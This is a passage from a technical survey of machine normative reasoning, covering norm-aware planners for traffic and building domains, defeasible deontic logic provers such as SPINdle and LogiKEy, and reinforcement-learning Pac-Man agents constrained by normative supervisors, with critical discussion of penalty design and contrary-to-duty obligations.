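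### Results in two test domains

Tummala and Inclezan compared their program with the older one in two domains. In the first, an agent crosses a building with nine rooms, some of them locked, on fire or contaminated. For example, its rules require it to use a key before a badge and normally to stay out of burning rooms unless it has protective equipment. In all 14 scenarios, the two programs found plans of the same length. The new program took 0.15 to 0.42 seconds and the older one took 2.3 to 3.4, probably because the older one also calculates percentages of permitted actions.

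In the 13 traffic scenarios, the old program was faster and always finished in under 2 seconds. The new one, which has to choose a good speed for every stretch of road, took 3.6 to 5.5 seconds in the ten scenarios with six possible speeds and 12.6 to 18.6 seconds in the three with eleven. An improved version ignores rules about actions the car cannot physically perform at the time. This cut the times to 2.6 to 3.4 seconds in the first ten scenarios and 4.5 to 6.0 seconds in the other three.

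The extra time led to better plans. The old normal agent sometimes drove at 5 mph on a road with a limit of 25, because speed did not affect the length of its plan. In six of the 13 scenarios, the old risky agent found a shorter plan than the new emergency agent because the risky agent did not stop for pedestrians or school buses.

One of these scenarios also shows a weakness in the new penalties. The car must drive from location 6 to location 4 while people are crossing at location 5. The old agent drives to location 5 at 65 mph and continues past the pedestrians at 15 mph. The new agent stops for them, but it approaches at 85 mph in a 25 mph zone and leaves at 45 mph in a 15 mph zone. By the listed durations, its trip takes 17 units and the old agent's takes 20. The policy protects people only through the rules about stopping, and the penalty for speeding does not increase beyond 20 mph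 over the limit, so when time comes first, nothing in the program discourages the car from speeding towards a crossing.

### Norms that depend on what the agent believes

A real car would often be unsure whether anyone is crossing. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) address this uncertainty in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* with the Doxastic Norm Compliance Optimization Problem ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). Each problem specifies the facts, the agent's beliefs, the decisions open to it, and a set of norms with positive weights. The task is to find the decision that minimises the total weight of the violated norms. The problem covers one decision at a time and includes no goals apart from the norms.

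In their example, a car believes that an emergency vehicle is approaching from behind but does not know whether there is a cyclist to its right. One norm, with weight 1, requires the car to move right for an emergency vehicle. Another, with weight 2, forbids it to move right if a cyclist is there. The violations cost:

| Decision | No cyclist | Cyclist present |
|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 |
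| Do not move right | 1 | 1 |

Someone who knew there was no cyclist would move right. The car has to decide from its beliefs, and Engesser and Ciabattoni have it assume the worst case for each decision. The worst case is 2 for moving and 1 for not moving, so the car does not move, even if the road beside it is clear. They reject averaging because the possibilities may not be equally likely, though Cignarale assumes they are for the miners. But their logic has no probabilities, so a cyclist with one chance in a thousand of being there counts as much as a probable one.

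They also show that writing the norms in terms of beliefs removes the gap between the two perspectives. The car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and must not move right if it cannot rule one out. These two conditions cannot both hold, so the weights no longer matter, and the uncertain car complies fully by not moving. More generally, if every norm depends only on what the agent believes and those beliefs are all true, the best decision according to the agent's beliefs is also the best according to the facts.

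This agreement comes partly from changing the norms. A car that blocks an ambulance next to an empty cycle lane violates a norm in the first version but not in the second. The new wording also brings back the problem of not looking, because a car that never checks for cyclists never has to make way. A designer would need to add a norm that requires the car to check.

Problems of this restricted kind translate efficiently into weighted MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem in which a solver must satisfy some conditions and minimise the total weight of the others it leaves unsatisfied. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the translation is correct and plan to implement and test it.

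Weights handle contrary-to-duty obligations well. If each of the three norms in the Chisholm set has weight 1, Jones incurs no penalty for helping his neighbours and telling them he is coming. The penalty is 1 if he stays at home without telling them he is coming, 1 if he helps unannounced, and 2 if he tells them but stays at home. This matches the ranking of the four worlds in dyadic deontic logic, except that the middle two tie, and here the ranking follows from the norms. If Jones stays at home, keeping quiet has the lower penalty for any positive weights, and the total still includes the penalty for violating his duty to help.

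Weights handle exceptions less well. Engesser and Ciabattoni suggest giving a more specific norm a higher weight than the general one. A taxi that a police officer waves into the bus lane would then enter it, as it should, but the program would still count a violation of the general ban. In AOPL, a strict rule that permits using the bus lane on the officer's signal overrides a defeasible ban, so the taxi does not violate the ban.

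### What a violation should cost

Most of these methods assume that violations can be weighed on a common scale. One argument for this is that an agent facing conflicting norms will break one or another and needs some basis for choosing. A common scale provides that basis even for combinations nobody anticipated, such as one serious violation against four minor ones. It also allows a norm to matter without overriding everything else. For example, a ban on building near recent shocks should probably delay a camp for a few hours, but not leave survivors outdoors all winter.

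The objection is that subtracting a penalty for each violation treats a duty like a toll. An agent that uses the utility formula of Shams and colleagues will break the building ban whenever it gains more than the penalty takes away, so how far the ban binds it depends on how much it values its other goals. If the camp were worth 36 instead of 18, the agent would accept seven violations for it instead of three, although shelters built near a shock would be no safer. The formula also doesn't represent any obligation that remains after a violation, although someone who breaks a promise for a good reason usually still owes an apology.

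Penalties also add up, so several minor violations can equal a serious one. On the original traffic scale, driving 8 mph too fast on three stretches incurs 3 points, the same as failing to stop for pedestrians. To prevent this for rules that protect people, Tummala and Inclezan raise the penalty for breaking the pedestrian and school bus rules to, say, 50 and add a constraint that discards any plan that incurs it. If every plan harms someone, as in the trolley problem, that constraint would leave the agent with no plan. They suggest replacing it in such cases with a priority level above both time and ordinary penalties, so that the agent first minimises harm to people.

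A strict priority order like this doesn't require specifying how much a gain at one level is worth at another, but the smallest difference at a higher level outweighs any difference below it. In emergency mode, the car will accept any number of ordinary penalty points to save one unit of time, which is why it drives at 85 mph in a 25 mph zone. In non-emergency mode, it will accept any delay to avoid one point. BOID's ranking of whole components has the same drawback.

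Tummala and Inclezan also mention a compromise in which the agent considers only plans within a maximum journey time and chooses the one with the fewest penalty points. An ambulance that has 40 time units to reach a patient would then have no reason to break further rules to arrive in 30. The designer has to set the time limit, but this is a more familiar task than deciding how many points a minute is worth.

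Weights can have the same effect as a strict order if the number of possible violations is limited. If a plan can contain at most nine minor violations of weight 1, giving each major violation a weight of 10 ensures that the minor ones never outweigh it. A planner that handles weights can therefore also protect some norms from being traded away, provided that somebody decides which ones. Tummala and Inclezan leave the penalties to experts in ethics and traffic regulation and offer their own three-point scale only as an illustration. They describe their approach as utilitarian and name the ethics of care as an alternative worth exploring. Engesser and Ciabattoni likewise leave the weights of interacting norms to the designer, who must also choose weights when violations serve as punishments for a learning agent.

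## Defeasible deontic logic and automated reasoning tools, from the 1990s

A planner can count violations only if it knows which norms apply. People often need to know this even when they aren't planning. A company may ask whether it must delete a customer's record, and a driver may ask whether today's ban on cars covers a trip to hospital. Defeasible deontic logic is used to answer such questions from a list of rules. It uses no weights, so when two rules conflict, somebody has to state which is stronger. *Houdini (unchained)* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2022) traces the algorithms for it back to work by Donald Nute, who also added deontic operators to the logic in the 1990s.

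### Facts, rules and attackers

The basic logic has no deontic operators. Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, lists its five ingredients and illustrates them with birds:

- Facts are beyond dispute, such as "Ethel is an emu".
- Strict rules have no exceptions: emus are birds.
- Defeasible rules hold unless something defeats them: birds typically fly.
- Defeaters block a conclusion without supporting the opposite one. If Ethel is heavy, the program no longer concludes that she flies, but it does not conclude that she can't.
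- A priority relation ranks conflicting rules. The rule that birds with broken wings do not fly beats the rule that birds fly.

*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) adapts defeasible logic to norms by marking each rule's arrow with O for obligation or P for permission. The rule "Order ⇒O Pay" means that anyone who places an order is obliged to pay. Its conclusion is O Pay rather than Pay, so a buyer who does not pay violates the obligation but creates no contradiction. Two permissions never conflict, since someone may be free both to pay and not to pay, but a permission conflicts with an obligation to do the opposite.

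To prove O q, the program first looks for an obligation rule for q whose conditions hold. It then checks every rule for ¬q. For each one, it must either show that a condition fails or find a stronger rule for q whose conditions hold; otherwise, the proof fails. It proves permissions in the same way, except that it checks only the obligation rules for ¬q.

One of their examples concerns a city that bans private cars on polluted weekends, with an exception for emergencies. With a priority added, the theory is:

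- r1: Weekend, Pollution ⇒O ¬Car
- r2: Emergency ⇒P Car
- r2 is stronger than r1.

On a polluted Saturday with no emergency, r1 is applicable. Its only attacker is r2, whose condition fails, so the program proves O ¬Car and the driver must leave the car at home. If somebody has to go to hospital, r2 is also applicable. No obligation rule stronger than r2 supports the ban, so the program can no longer prove O ¬Car. It can prove P Car, because the only attacker is r1 and r2 is stronger, so the driver breaks no norm by driving.

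Without the priority, the ban would still fail, because r1 would not be stronger than r2. But the program could not prove P Car, so driving would be only weakly permitted. This matters if another rule has P Car as a condition, because only a proven permission can trigger that rule.

The exception also has to be a permission or a defeater. Governatori and colleagues show this with a ban on U-turns at traffic lights that does not apply where a sign allows them. If a programmer writes the exception as a stronger obligation, every driver who sees the sign must make a U-turn.

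Several rules can together override the rules against a conclusion, even when none of them could do so alone. In Maher's example, two rules support the conclusion that a platypus is a mammal, one because it is a monotreme and the other because it has fur. Two rules oppose that conclusion, one because it lays eggs and the other because it has a bill. The monotreme rule overrides the egg rule and the fur rule overrides the bill rule, so together they prove that the platypus is a mammal.

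### The broken promise

For duties that arise from a breach, Governatori and colleagues use a reparation operator, written ⊗. A rule with the conclusion a ⊗ b makes a obligatory, and also makes b obligatory if a is not done. A promise then needs one rule:

Promise ⇒O Keep ⊗ Apologise.

Given the facts that you made a promise and did not keep it, the program proves O Keep, finds that you have violated it, and moves along the chain to prove O Apologise. If you kept the promise, it stops at the first duty. The broken duty stays in the output as a record of the violation, which constrained input/output logic loses. The program cannot derive the pragmatic oddity as a single duty, because the language has no "and" to combine keeping the promise with apologising for breaking it.

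Governatori and colleagues explain the second duty as the result of a violation, but their formal definition also counts a duty as violated when the facts do not include its fulfilment. Suppose you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday. On Monday the database contains the promise but no record that you kept it, so the program already concludes that you ought to apologise. To avoid this, the programmer has to delay the query until the deadline or add times to the rules.

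The operator also changes what counts as compliance. In another of their examples, a customer has to pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay 5% interest, or else pay 10%. If the contract consists of three separate rules, a customer who pays late and adds the 10% has violated two of them. If it is a single chain, the same customer has complied, although to a lower degree, which Governatori and colleagues think is how the law would see it.

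That is plausible for late payment but less so for their example from an Australian statute of 2009, which forbids lending and other credit activities without a licence. They encode the ban and its civil penalty of 2,000 units as a chain, so an unlicensed lender who pays the penalty counts as having complied to a lower degree. But the same section also allows up to two years in prison, which suggests that the legislature did not regard paying as an acceptable alternative. Similarly, a friend might accept an apology for a broken promise without agreeing that it was a lesser way of keeping the promise. The chain gives the right duties in all these cases, and only its treatment of compliance is doubtful.

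### Linear time and SPINdle

Maher proved in 2001 that a program can compute every conclusion of a propositional defeasible theory in linear time, so doubling the theory's length roughly doubles the processing time. Governatori and colleagues proved the same for their version with obligations, permissions and chains, measuring a theory's length by its number of rules plus the number of times propositions occur in them.

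The algorithm shrinks the theory as it runs. It deletes each proved proposition from the conditions of all the rules that mention it, and deletes any rule that depends on a refuted proposition. A rule with no conditions left is ready to apply. No deletion has to be repeated, so the total work is limited by the length of the original theory. By contrast, cautious reasoning in Reiter's default logic is co-NP-hard even for very simple rules, so no known algorithm for it is fast in every case.

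The result applies only to rules without variables. A rule about all birds must be replaced with one copy per bird, so Maher's five rules become nine when there are two birds. A rule about pairs of customers would need a million copies for a database of 1,000 customers. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) gives the corresponding result for a variant designed for large data sets, in which inference takes linear time for propositional theories but exponential time for arbitrary ones.

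The best-known prover for defeasible logic is SPINdle, an open-source Java program. Lam and Governatori report in *The making of SPINdle* that it can handle theories with over a million rules and can run either on its own or inside another application. It supports both the basic logic and versions with modal operators such as O, for obligation. A fast prover is useful to an agent that must consult its norms before every move, like the Pac-Man players to which researchers later attached such a prover.

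Cristani and colleagues compared SPINdle with Houdini, their own prover for the basic logic, on 500 randomly generated theories of different sizes. For theories with 10,000 rules and 40 conditions per rule, which are longer than most contracts, Houdini took 0.67 seconds on average and SPINdle 1.17. Most of this was loading time, and reasoning took 0.03 and 0.11 seconds respectively. Houdini used about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much memory as SPINdle. The two programs ran on different versions of Java, which may explain part of the difference in performance.

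### LogiKEy: testing many logics with one set of tools

SPINdle's users have to accept defeasible logic, or one of its variants, as the right logic for their norms. In *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre doubt that logicians will soon agree on the most suitable deontic logic. Their method, LogiKEy, lets a user try several logics on the same norms. It translates each logic into higher-order logic, which can generalise about properties and functions as well as individuals. Powerful provers already exist for higher-order logic because mathematicians and software engineers use it to check proofs.

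The translation follows the possible-worlds semantics, so a deontic formula becomes a function that takes a world and returns "true" or "false". The dyadic obligation O(B|A) becomes the statement that B holds in every A-world that is at least as good as all the other A-worlds. For Åqvist's system E, the translation takes about 30 lines of code in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The user can then write formulas in deontic notation, and Isabelle passes them to automatic provers, which look for a proof, and to model finders, which look for a set of worlds in which the formulas are all true.

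By 2019, Benzmüller and his collaborators had encoded SDL, system E, and Carmo and Jones's logic of ideal and actual obligations, and had begun experimenting with the input/output operations out1 and out2. These operations were harder to encode because the method translates truth conditions, which the norms of input/output logic lack.

One test used the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, which requires companies to process personal data lawfully and, if they process it unlawfully, to erase it. Benzmüller and colleagues added a contractual duty to keep lawfully processed data, and the fact that a company had unlawfully processed the data of a man called Peter. These four statements have the same structure as the Chisholm set. In SDL, the model finder found no model, and a prover derived a contradiction within a few milliseconds. The provers also derived duties to erase Peter's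 data, to keep it, and to kill a woman called Mary, who has nothing to do with the case.

In system E, the model finder found a model of the four statements and a counter-model to the duty to kill Mary. Benzmüller and colleagues do not report testing whether the company ought to erase Peter's data in this version. System E allows deontic but not factual detachment, so the unconditional duty would be to keep the data, because in the best worlds the company processes it lawfully and keeps it. To get the right advice, the user has to ask what is obligatory given that the processing was unlawful.

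The tools have also checked general claims about the logics. One is the principle that doing something permitted does not change our other obligations. A prover confirmed that it holds in system E whenever the ranking of worlds is transitive. A model finder then produced a non-transitive ranking in which the principle still holds, so the principle is not equivalent to transitivity.

In the largest case study, David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller formalised an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. It starts from the premise that I act for some purpose and concludes that every agent who acts for purposes has a right to freedom and well-being. They combined an extended version of Carmo and Jones's logic with a logic for words such as "I", whose reference depends on the speaker. The provers exposed some minor flaws in the argument, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller repaired, and Isabelle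 verified that the conclusion follows from the formal premises. This does not establish that the premises are true, and philosophers have disputed the argument for decades.

The main drawback of this flexibility is that higher-order logic is undecidable, so no program can settle every question in it. The provers searched for a contradiction in the system E version of the data protection case until they reached their time limit. Only the model showed that the rules were consistent, since a timeout alone proves nothing. Isabelle's model finders search only for finite models, so they could not find one for a temporal version of stit logic whose models are all infinite.

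Each new logic also needs a pen-and-paper proof that its translation is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid exactly when its translation is. Benzmüller and colleagues call representing a logic in this way an art. By 2019 they had tested the method on examples like these and left its use in cars and smart homes to future research.

### Questions for an input/output code

Steen's *Goal-Directed Decision Procedures for Input/Output Logics* handles the four basic input/output operations more directly. His procedures take a code, some facts and a proposition x, and determine whether x is in the output. They don't list the output, which is infinite because it contains everything the requirements imply.

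For out1, the procedure collects every norm whose condition follows from the facts, then uses an ordinary theorem prover to check whether their requirements together imply x. For out3, it adds these requirements to the facts, finds any norms that they trigger, and repeats until the requirements imply x or no further norm applies. Each round uses up at least one norm, so the procedure always finishes if the prover does. Steen built a version for propositional logic that runs in a web browser.

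The procedure for out2 has to reason by cases. For each norm, it gathers all the norms whose requirements are at least as strong and checks whether the facts guarantee that at least one of their conditions holds. For example, the driverless taxi must drive slowly in snow and also in rain. If the sensor reports "snow or rain", the procedure correctly outputs that the taxi must drive slowly.

As published, however, the procedure misses other cases, despite a proof that it is complete. Suppose the taxi must drive slowly in snow and switch on its warning lights in rain. Given "snow or rain", out2 requires the taxi to drive slowly or switch on the lights, since one of the two is required in either case. But the procedure checks each norm separately, because neither requirement implies the other. Neither snow nor rain is certain, so it returns no. The procedure for out4 has the same gap because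 it uses the same step.

The procedures also cover only the unconstrained operations. In the example of the cottage with a forbidden dog, the unconstrained output is contradictory, so the program would return "yes" to every query about the tenant's duties.

### Reasons as defaults

John Horty connects norms with defeasible rules through the idea of a reason. In the earlier example of the drowning child, the defaults about keeping a promise and saving a life each give the agent a reason to act, and a priority between the defaults marks the second reason as stronger. Benzmüller and colleagues note that Horty's theory is based on Reiter's default logic, in which conflicting defaults can produce several extensions.

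Maher credits Nute with observing that when one rule supports a, another supports ¬a, and neither has priority, default logic can apply either rule, while defeasible logic applies neither because each defeats the other. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a park where one rule forbids vehicles to enter and another requires them to enter in an emergency. If the rules are unranked, an ambulance responding to an emergency has no duty to enter and no duty to stay out, so both are weakly permitted.

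Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, object that such caution excludes viable obligations too early. Their system is credulous, meaning that it accepts an obligation if at least one extension contains it. Each line of a proof carries two lists, one of things that the premises must imply and one of things that they must not. In their example, a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, the small leather boxes used in Jewish prayer, unless it is night. The line stating this duty has his being male and praying in the first list and its being night in the second. If the fact that it is night is added to the premises, checking that line alone shows that the duty no longer follows. Piazza and Sabatini prove that the system can derive every credulous consequence of a set of norms.

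The better approach depends on how the program's answer is used. Suppose the park has a gate that stays shut for any vehicle with a duty not to enter. A cautious program finds no such duty for the ambulance and opens the gate, while a credulous one finds the duty in one of the two extensions and keeps the gate shut. But if the program is meant to warn drivers about rules they may be breaking, the credulous answer is more useful, because the cautious one suggests that the driver is free to enter or stay out, although either choice breaks a rule.

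Defeasible logic is also more cautious than a reasoner that accepts whatever all the extensions have in common. In the earlier example of the economists, it accepts neither the prediction of inflation nor the prediction of deflation, so it does not reach the doubtful conclusion that there will be a downturn. But it also fails to conclude that the student torn between Amsterdam and Utrecht will have difficulty finding a house, although that conclusion seemed justified.

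### Comparing the tools

| | SPINdle | LogiKEy | Steen's procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of norms | single propositions and their negations | whatever the encoded logic allows, including "all" and "some" | any formula of the underlying logic |
| Exceptions and priorities | built in | depend on the encoded logic | none |
| Speed | linear without variables | no guarantee of an answer | always finish in propositional logic |
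| Answer | list of conclusions | proof or counter-model | yes or no |

The restriction to single propositions limits what defeasible deontic logic can express. It cannot state a duty to repair or replace a damaged book as a rule, because a rule's conclusion cannot contain "or". A chain would turn it into a duty to repair the book, with replacement only as second best. Benzmüller and colleagues also criticise the defeasible reasoner of Governatori's team because its users cannot easily switch to another kind of normative logic. But most of LogiKEy's extra power is of little use to an agent that needs an answer before its next move. The two tools suit different stages of the work, so a designer could use LogiKEy to look for contradictions in a set of norms, then encode the norms for a faster prover.

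A proof in defeasible logic is close to the explanation a person would want, because it includes the rule that supports the conclusion, the rules that oppose it and the reason each opposing rule fails. A list of conclusions leaves this out, so *Extraction of Defeasible Proofs as Explanations*, by Pasetto, Cristani and colleagues, works on recovering the proofs from Houdini, which by then also handled deontic rules. LogiKEy's advantage is that it can show why something is not a duty, with a counter-model in which all the rules hold and the supposed duty does not.

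All these tools need someone to write the rules. Benzmüller and colleagues ideally want a team of logicians, lawyers, ethicists and practitioners to write them, partly because many terms in legal texts are deliberately vague. *Efficient Defeasible Reasoning Systems* is more optimistic, arguing that people without training can easily understand simple rules and priorities.

Rules that are easy to read can still be hard to write correctly, even for experts. Governatori and colleagues define a second chain operator, for permissions in order of preference, and apply it to the United States Copyright Act. The Act lets a copyright owner choose statutory damages, a sum that the court normally sets between $750 and $30,000 per work, instead of compensation for the actual loss. They encode this as a permission to claim actual damages, followed by a permission to claim statutory damages. By their definition,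 however, the second permission holds only if the program has refuted the first. Contrary to the Act, an owner who is entitled to actual damages therefore has no express permission to claim statutory damages instead.

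## Reinforcement learning under a formal set of norms, from 2017

Researchers have attached provers for defeasible logic to reinforcement learning agents. Such an agent tries actions in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, after each one. From many trials it learns a policy, which picks an action in every state to maximize the total reward over time.

A policy contains no rules that an inspector could compare with a norm. The Pac-Man players discussed below, for example, rate each move with a weighted sum of features such as the distance to a ghost. The weights predict points but don't specify what the player may do. A designer can subtract points for bad behaviour during training, but this only produces different weights. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, cites a 2017 objection by Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz that if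 the designer has chosen such rewards badly, someone who can examine only the policy will find it hard or impossible to work out what went wrong. Changing a norm also requires retraining the agent.

### Norms in temporal logic

In 2018, Kasenberg and Scheutz stated the norms separately from the reward. They used linear temporal logic, whose formulas describe sequences of events with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A ban on the bus lane becomes "always, the taxi is not in the bus lane". Their method turns each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks whether the agent's history still satisfies the formula. Each norm has a weight, and if the agent cannot satisfy them all, it looks for the behaviour whose violations have the lowest total weight. As in norm-aware planning, this raises the question of who sets the weights.

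The method requires a model of the environment, including the probability that each action leads to each state. It also shares the limits of temporal logic, which describes what happens and has no operator for what ought to happen. A violation is a mismatch between what happens and what ought to happen, so a formula cannot make one duty depend on the breach of another. Neufeld adds that temporal logic has no natural way to express strong permissions and cannot account for counts-as rules.

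### A prover between the game and the player

In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze and wins by eating all the food pellets. Two ghosts wander at random, and touching one loses the game. But after Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts are "scared" for a while, and it can eat them for 200 points each. A "vegan" Pac-Man must obey a norm against eating ghosts.

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, enforce this norm with a program called a normative supervisor, which they attach to a player that has already learned the game. Before each move, the supervisor does the following:

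1. It translates the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into facts and combines them with the norms to form a defeasible theory. Suppose a scared ghost is two cells to the north. If Pac-Man moves north, the ghost might step into the same cell, so a counts-as rule cautiously classifies the move as eating the ghost.
2. It sends the theory to SPINdle, the prover for defeasible deontic logic. From the ban on eating ghosts, SPINdle derives a ban on moving north.
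3. It removes the forbidden moves from the list, and the policy picks the one it rates highest among the rest.
4. If every move is forbidden, it looks for the least bad. It assumes each move in turn to be obligatory and gives it a score, the number of rules that apply minus the number that the assumption defeats. The policy then chooses among the moves with the highest score.

The last step is inspired by Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher. He held that when commands of the Vedas conflict, one should prefer the command that conflicts with the fewest others.

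Neufeld and colleagues trained the player on 250 games and tested each set of norms on 1,000. The maze had 97 food pellets, and the highest possible score was 2,170, or 1,370 if the player ate no ghosts.

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | about 1,740 |
| Vegan | 90.7% | 1,210 | 43 |
| Vegetarian (only blue ghosts forbidden) | 89.3% | 1,344 | no blue, about 790 orange |
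| Vegan, and power pellets forbidden | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Vegan, and the areas around power pellets forbidden | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The vegan norm prevented almost all the ghost-eating without noticeably reducing the number of wins. SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average for theories that rarely exceeded 50 rules, and the search for a least bad move took about 46 milliseconds in the few cases that required it.

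Much simpler methods did about as well on this norm. Neufeld and colleagues also trained a player that could not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones, so it learned to avoid all ghosts. Without a supervisor, it ate 67 ghosts in 1,000 games and scored 1,208. In 2019, Noothigattu and colleagues had reduced the number to 0.03 ghosts per game by training one policy for points and another for compliance, and switching between them. The supervisor's advantages are that it records each violation and that one can change the norms without retraining the player.

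These records show why Pac-Man ate the 43 ghosts. In nearly every case, it was in a corridor with a scared ghost on either side, so any move, even standing still, might lead to eating one. Once in 2,000 games, a single ghost trapped it in a dead end. The supervisor checks only the next move, so it cannot steer Pac-Man away from such places in advance.

A less well-trained player committed another kind of violation by entering a power pellet's cell at the same moment as the blue ghost. The game made the ghost scared before determining the outcome of the collision, so Pac-Man ate it. The ghost was not yet scared when Pac-Man chose the move, so no rule forbade the move. Neufeld and colleagues added a norm against approaching power pellets when a ghost is near, and the violations stopped. The better-trained player committed none even without the extra norm.

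Extra norms can also make the game hard or impossible to win. When power pellets were forbidden, Pac-Man could still win but rarely did. Its policy had never learned that the cells with pellets were off limits, so it kept recommending moves into them. The supervisor blocked those moves, and the second-best move was sometimes to stand still, which Pac-Man did until a ghost arrived. When the ban covered whole areas that also contained food, winning became impossible, and Pac-Man complied and lost every game.

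In another test, Pac-Man was free to eat any ghost once it had broken the vegan norm. It broke the norm 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues attribute the rise from 43 violations to continued learning, since the points for permitted ghosts drew the player into more situations where a violation was unavoidable. The explanation is plausible, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

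They tested a contrary-to-duty obligation on one recorded position. The rule, modelled on Forrester's gentle murder paradox, was that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. One scared ghost was directly to the east and another was around the corner to the northwest, so every available action, including stopping, broke the vegan norm. With the new rule, going east or west broke two norms and stopping broke only one, and the supervisor recommended stopping.

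### Obligations as weak constraints

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) presents a supervisor built with answer set programming instead of SPINdle. The supervisor expresses norms as weak constraints, which penalise an answer set rather than discard it. Each penalty has a weight and a level, and the solver minimises the total at the highest level first. An obligation to mail a letter becomes a weak constraint that penalises every answer set in which mailing it is not obligatory.

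All their programs share a core set of rules. For each action, the solver guesses whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent performs it. It discards any answer set in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, or in which the agent omits an obligatory action or performs a forbidden one. Small penalties at the lowest level remove obligations that no norm imposes.

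Ross's paradox about the letter then does not arise. The program has two best answer sets, and in both, mailing the letter is obligatory and burning it is not. In one of them the agent both mails and burns the letter, but adding a rule that nobody can mail and burn the same letter removes that answer set.

In Plato's dilemma, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but a child needs urgent help. SDL derives every possible obligation from this conflict. In the answer set encoding, the duty to help has a higher level than the duty to keep the appointment, and a constraint rules out doing both, so the only optimal answer set requires the parent to help.

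The hardest example is another version of Prakken and Sergot's cottage, with three rules: there must be no fence; if there is one, it must be white; and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. The second rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation and the third is an exception. Treating both as exceptions would permit a white fence, when it is still a violation, though a lesser one than a fence of another colour. Hatschka and colleagues attach the exception to both of the other rules, so a fence by the sea can be any colour, while a white fence inland still incurs the penalty for having a fence.

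An answer set never contains an obligation that the agent fails to meet, so it cannot represent a duty and its breach together. They do not discuss this limitation of the core. If the Chisholm set is encoded in this way and Jones stays at home, the program correctly forbids him to tell his neighbours that he is coming, but his duty to help them is missing from the answer set and appears only as a penalty.

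Hatschka and colleagues tested their supervisor on the same game, again with 250 games of training and 1,000 of evaluation. With the vegan norm, the player won 91.2 per cent of its games and ate 31 ghosts, while the SPINdle version won 90.7 per cent and ate 43. These differences are also small enough to be chance. The gain in speed is clearer, with an average running time of 6.7 seconds against 10.1 for the SPINdle version.

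For the vegetarian norm, they report that their player won less often, 90.6 per cent of games against 94, and suggest that it preferred losing a game to eating a ghost. But the 94 per cent comes from an early trial of only 100 games, described in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues. In the later run of 1,000 games, the SPINdle version won 89.3 per cent, so there is no deficit to explain.

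To encode the norm "do not eat the ghost", the program had to ban particular moves for each relative position of Pac-Man and the ghosts. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that even simple obligations can need many weak constraints. They also expect difficulty with duties to maintain a condition. For example, keeping a child dry may require keeping the child indoors before it starts to rain.

### Punishing what the prover forbids

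Both supervisors correct a player that has learned nothing about the norms. A self-driving car with such a supervisor might plan a route along a private road, discover at the entrance that it may not enter, and have to turn round. If the street leading there is one-way, the car has no lawful move left.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) therefore uses the prover, SPINdle, during training. The agent learns two predictions for each action, one for its ordinary reward and one for punishments. Whenever SPINdle derives that the chosen action is forbidden in the current state, the agent receives a fixed punishment. Neufeld tried two ways of combining the predictions. One adds them after multiplying the predicted punishment by a weight, and the other minimises predicted punishment first and uses predicted reward only to break ties.

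Neufeld proves that the size of the punishment does not affect which policies have the lowest expected total, because doubling every punishment doubles every total. The designer therefore doesn't need to tune the size of the punishment under the second method, but under the first still has to find a weight large enough to outweigh the reward.

The first test used a grid of 5 by 3 cells with one ghost. The norm said only that Pac-Man must be benevolent, and counts-as rules added that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. A second test used the large maze, with both ghosts counting as persons. Each result comes from 1,000 games:

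| Player | Small maze: won | Small maze: ghosts eaten | Large maze: won | Large maze: ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 851 | 90.8% | 1,669 |
| Supervisor only | 46.6% | 0 | 91.1% | 43 |
| Norm-guided learning only | 82.0% | 142 | 91.9% | 34 |
| Both | 86.3% | 1 | 90.4% | 21 |

In the small maze, the supervisor alone prevented every violation but made the player perform much worse, and learning the norms first restored its performance. In the large maze, the supervisor did not reduce performance. With learning alone, the player still committed some avoidable violations, so combining learning with the supervisor worked best in both mazes, and Neufeld recommends doing so.

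These figures for the large maze come from the weighted sum. The method that puts avoiding punishment strictly first failed there because Pac-Man stayed in its starting position, where it could never break a norm.

The agent can learn only the distinctions that its features represent. When Neufeld added a permission to eat blue ghosts, the norm-guided player in the large maze did not use it, because its features recorded how many ghosts were nearby but not their colour. With separate features for the two colours, it ate about 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones. A player with only the supervisor used the permission without any change to its features, because the supervisor received the colours separately.

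### Counting violations

Norm-guided learning has a more serious weakness with contrary-to-duty obligations. If all available actions are forbidden, they bring the same punishment, and the agent picks the one with the highest reward. Neufeld shows this with a merchant who collects wood and ore and takes them to market. The merchant must stay out of areas where bandits attack, but if attacked in one, it must negotiate, and handing over its goods counts as negotiating. On the map, it has to cross one such area. After norm-guided training, the merchant avoided a second dangerous area that it did not need to cross. In the area it had to cross, however, it fought the bandits, because fighting brought the same punishment as negotiating and let it keep its goods.

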